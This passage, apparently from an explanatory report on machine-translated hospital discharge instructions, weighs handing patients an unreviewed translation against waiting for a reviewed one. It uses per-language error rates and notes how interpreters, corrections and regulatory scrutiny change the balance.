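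Under these assumptions, both choices change when translation errors harm 40 people, the number whom a perfect translation would save. Handing over the draft is better than holding it back only below that number. Seattle's Spanish results suggest that Spanish belongs in the left-hand column. The tested system's Somali seems to belong in the right-hand column, because 92% of Somali sections had a clinically impactful error. Chinese is harder to place because its results vary so much between systems and studies.

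The figures also depend on what other help the patient gets. An interpreter who explains the instructions well would lower the 60, making it safer to wait for a reviewed page. A read-through that exposes errors would lower the 16 or the 60 that the machine adds, making it safer to hand over the draft. The last row holds only if corrections reach the patient. If the hospital can't reach her by phone, she will keep following the first version.

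The review rule doesn't permit hospitals to choose the top row. They still owe patients accurate and timely help, which a page in English usually doesn't provide. But a hospital may see the risks differently, because a bad machine translation leaves written evidence of the error, and a patient's failure to understand English instructions may not. If regulators examine only the translations hospitals hand out, they will miss patients like the one with the neck collar.
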